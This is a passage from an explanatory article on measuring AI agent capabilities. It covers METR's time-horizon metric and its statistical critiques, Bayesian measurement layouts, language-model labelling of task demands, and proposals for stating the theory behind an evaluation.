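| Including public tasks | Leaving them out lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40% and changes most others by 5% to 10% |

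A model can get a lower 50% horizon by doing better on easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed its data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few easy failures had made the curve shallower, which raised the model's predicted success rate on long tasks. Without them the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

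METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by combining METR's approach with item response theory. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models, and let the data decide how difficulty rises with human time:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + an effect of the task's family + the task's own deviation

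The families are groups of similar tasks. METR's formula makes f a straight line. The fitted f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The fitted curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line.

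This corrects the time horizon more than it refutes it. Nguyen and Fithian still find that human time tracks AI difficulty well overall, and they don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. *How to game the METR plot*, a more sceptical post on LessWrong, points out that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models' horizons lay in 2025. It also suggests that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy. The larger suite reduces the first problem, but whether the horizon adds much to accuracy remains a fair question whenever agents fail for reasons unrelated to task length, as B does.

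### Inferring several abilities at once

To infer an agent's abilities from its task results, an evaluator has to record what each task requires. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) develops a method for this called a measurement layout. The evaluator labels the demands of every task beforehand and specifies how abilities and demands combine to produce success. A program then uses one agent's results to infer its likely abilities.

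An agent that fails to find a reward behind a wall may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may forget which wall it was, or may be unable to get round the wall. If the agent does well on other tasks that need just as much memory and navigation, it probably failed because it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist. This method needs no results from other agents, but it needs tasks that combine these demands in many ways.

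In a simple layout with two abilities, a₁ and a₂, and matching demands, d₁ and d₂, the chance of success might be

σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂)

Suppose a repair agent has a level of 2 at tracing faults and 6 at handling unfamiliar rules. A fault demands 4 of the first and 2 of the second. The formula gives σ(−2) × σ(4), or about 12%. Multiplying makes sense if the agent needs both abilities. If strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, the evaluator might average the two margins instead, which gives σ(1), or 73%. The evaluator has to use knowledge of the task to choose between such formulas, and a bad choice will distort the inferred abilities.

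Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents search a simulated arena for a reward. Knowing nothing about how the agents worked, they labelled 69 tasks by the reward's size, distance and direction. They then inferred each agent's navigation ability, its eyesight, any preference for left or right, and how much of its behaviour remained unexplained. An agent called Juohmaru, which had a success rate of 54%, did worse as rewards became smaller or more distant, as expected. Another agent, Sparklemotion, had a success rate of 36% and showed no such pattern, so its inferred abilities explain less of its behaviour.

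To check the predictions, they held back a fifth of the tasks, inferred the abilities from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. The layout predicted the held-back results better than the agent's average did for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%. There is little room to improve on the average when an agent nearly always passes or fails.

Nobody knew the contestants' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues also tested their method on 30 simulated agents whose abilities were known. Half of the team created the agents, and the other half tried to infer their abilities from how they did on a test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects continue to exist. The second group described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at identifying what was wrong with agents that understood object permanence but had one other problem, such as poor memory.

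They missed the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. So the method doesn't protect against shortcuts the evaluator didn't think of. The layout was also wrong when it left out something that mattered. One simulated agent understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups, but the layout didn't record the type of task, so its estimate was that the agent lacked the ability. The 75% is encouraging, but both halves of the team knew the test and the abilities involved, which outsiders testing a real agent may not.

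In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to a contest in which AI agents had to cooperate with others. They found that some low-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities than entries that beat them, and that the top entries tended to do well where the task required no cooperation. The contest's organisers had separately reported that the winner used a hard-coded strategy for particular environments.

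### Labelling tasks on demand scales

People can label a few dozen arenas by hand, but large benchmarks have thousands of tasks. Zhou and colleagues addressed this problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Experts write a scale for each ability that describes what a task at each level requires, and a language model uses the descriptions to label every task. Evaluators can use the labels to describe what a benchmark tests, profile a model's abilities, and train a separate program that predicts from a new task's labels whether the model will succeed.

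Prunty and colleagues used the same approach with measurement layouts to profile six AI systems. They wrote scales from 0 to 5 for 18 abilities, such as working memory and planning, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each label about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Each step up a scale multiplies the difficulty by the same factor.

The labels are the weakest part of the method. The two models' labels for attention and for remembering to do something later were almost unrelated, so Prunty and colleagues dropped both abilities. The models usually agreed to within one level on the other 16 abilities, but they can agree on a label that is wrong. Prunty and colleagues argue that the labelling model only applies criteria that people wrote, which removes some of the circularity of having a language model judge what is difficult for language models.

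Demands also tend to occur together. A question that needs a lot of planning usually needs a lot of memory too, and then no formula can determine which one caused a failure. Prunty and colleagues merged the 16 abilities into 8 for this reason. None of the 8 had a question at level 5, and few questions reached level 4, so a very strong model's ability can exceed what these scales measure, as it can with METR's suite.

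Much of what makes an agent's task difficult isn't in the instructions. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that predictions of a coding task's difficulty improve when they use the state of the program, the tests and the correct patch as well as the instructions. A person or model that labelled the leap-year task from the customer's complaint alone wouldn't know how many files the wrong date passes through.

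### Finding out what makes a task hard

According to Voudouris and colleagues, neither averages nor the usual form of item response theory identifies what causes success or failure, which they consider the most important step. In item response theory, a task counts as difficult because many systems failed it, and a system counts as able because it passed tasks that others failed. Two tasks can have the same difficulty for different reasons, and an evaluator gets no guidance on how to write a new task of that difficulty.

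If a capability is a disposition, as they hold, then measuring it takes three steps:

1. Propose which features of the task affect success.
2. Measure those features without using the AI system's results.
3. Vary the features and record how the chance of success changes.

Before starting, the evaluator must also state which system is the subject.

They illustrate this with arithmetic. An evaluator might propose that success depends on the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits, and how complicated the carrying is. All three are visible in the problem itself. The evaluator then writes problems at many combinations and runs the same system several times on each. With the carrying held constant, the results might look like these invented ones:

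| | 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 steps** | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| **4 steps** | 97% | 93% | 70% |
| **8 steps** | 95% | 85% | 30% |

The average is 84%, but the table is more useful because it shows that extra steps hardly affect success with short numbers but reduce it greatly with long ones. If a single figure is needed for each number length, the evaluator can report the largest number of steps at which the system still succeeds at least 90% of the time. This is eight steps with two-digit numbers, four with four-digit numbers and two with eight-digit numbers. None of these figures would change if other systems took the test.

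For the repair agent, the evaluator could plant the same leap-year fault behind one, two, four and eight files, then repeat the series with a company calendar. The results for agents A and B would differ immediately.

Voudouris and colleagues also want to use such curves to predict behaviour outside the tested range, for instance on attacks too dangerous to try. They would test harmless tasks that share the relevant features and extend the curve. Extending it is risky when features interact. An evaluator who had stopped at four digits would have seen no result below 85% in the table and had little warning of the drop to 30%.

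METR's time horizon follows part of this procedure, since people's working times don't depend on the AI's results. But working time is only a proxy for what makes a task hard for a model, such as the number of files or the amount of unfamiliar material. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that it tracks these things unevenly.

### Prediction without a theory

Many evaluators would reply that they don't need causes if they can predict what an agent will do. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits a simple one-ability model to agents' results. Given one success and one failure picked at random, the fitted model assigns the success the higher probability 93.7% of the time. The model was fitted to these same results, so the figure shows that it summarizes past results well, not that it can forecast new ones. But *Agent psychometrics* predicts the difficulty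 of new coding tasks without a theory of why they are hard, and Tešić and colleagues describe how general-purpose machine learning can similarly predict success on new tasks.

Voudouris and colleagues accept that item response theory predicts well and is useful for comparisons, but they deny that it measures a capability. Good predictions may be all a company needs if it will use a repair agent on faults much like those in the test.

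The forecast becomes less reliable when the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose every test program with a company calendar also had faults spread over many files. A theory-free model could predict the test results perfectly but would have no basis for predicting how an agent would do on a program with a company calendar and a fault in one file. A measurement layout fitted to the same results would do no better, because the two demands always occurred together. A better set of tasks helps, but an evaluator needs at least a rough theory to think of varying the calendar and the number of files separately.

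The harder problem for Voudouris and colleagues is still the missing theory of what makes tasks difficult for AI models. Number of files is only a guess. They answer that early thermometers were useful before anyone had the right theory of heat, because researchers stated their assumptions and corrected them. That's a good argument for starting, but it also means that today's capability measurements could be wrong in ways a plain score isn't. (Voudouris and one of his co-authors, José Hernández-Orallo, also helped to develop measurement layouts, so they are partly arguing for their own alternative.)

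### Stating the theory

If several theories are defensible, a reader needs to know which one the evaluator used. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card with four parts. An evaluator of the repair agents might fill it in like this:

| Part of the card | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| What does a higher score mean? | The agent can repair faults that run through more files |
| What structure do the tasks have? | Each needs fault-tracing and an understanding of the calendar, and neither can replace the other |
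| Which sources of variation does the evaluator average over, and which stay fixed? | The result averages over five runs and three wordings; the harness and the token budget stay fixed |
| Does the conclusion hold under another theory? | No: A and B tie on average score but differ once the analysis separates the two abilities |

The fourth part takes the most work, but it is worth doing because the choice of skills in an analysis can change the conclusion about what a model can do. Jo and Wilson showed this in their own experiment by analysing the same models' answers using two sets of skills. In the first analysis, poor results on questions about film recommendations could only count against a model's social reasoning. The second also included world knowledge, so it could attribute many of those mistakes to missing knowledge, and it gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

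Developers who use benchmarks only to check quickly whether a change has helped may find such a card excessive. Jo and Wilson don't object to rough scores for that purpose, but they want the assumptions stated because other people often reuse the scores to make claims about progress or safety. The assumptions on a completed card may still be false, but a critic can pick one out, such as the claim that an agent needs both abilities, and design tasks to test it.
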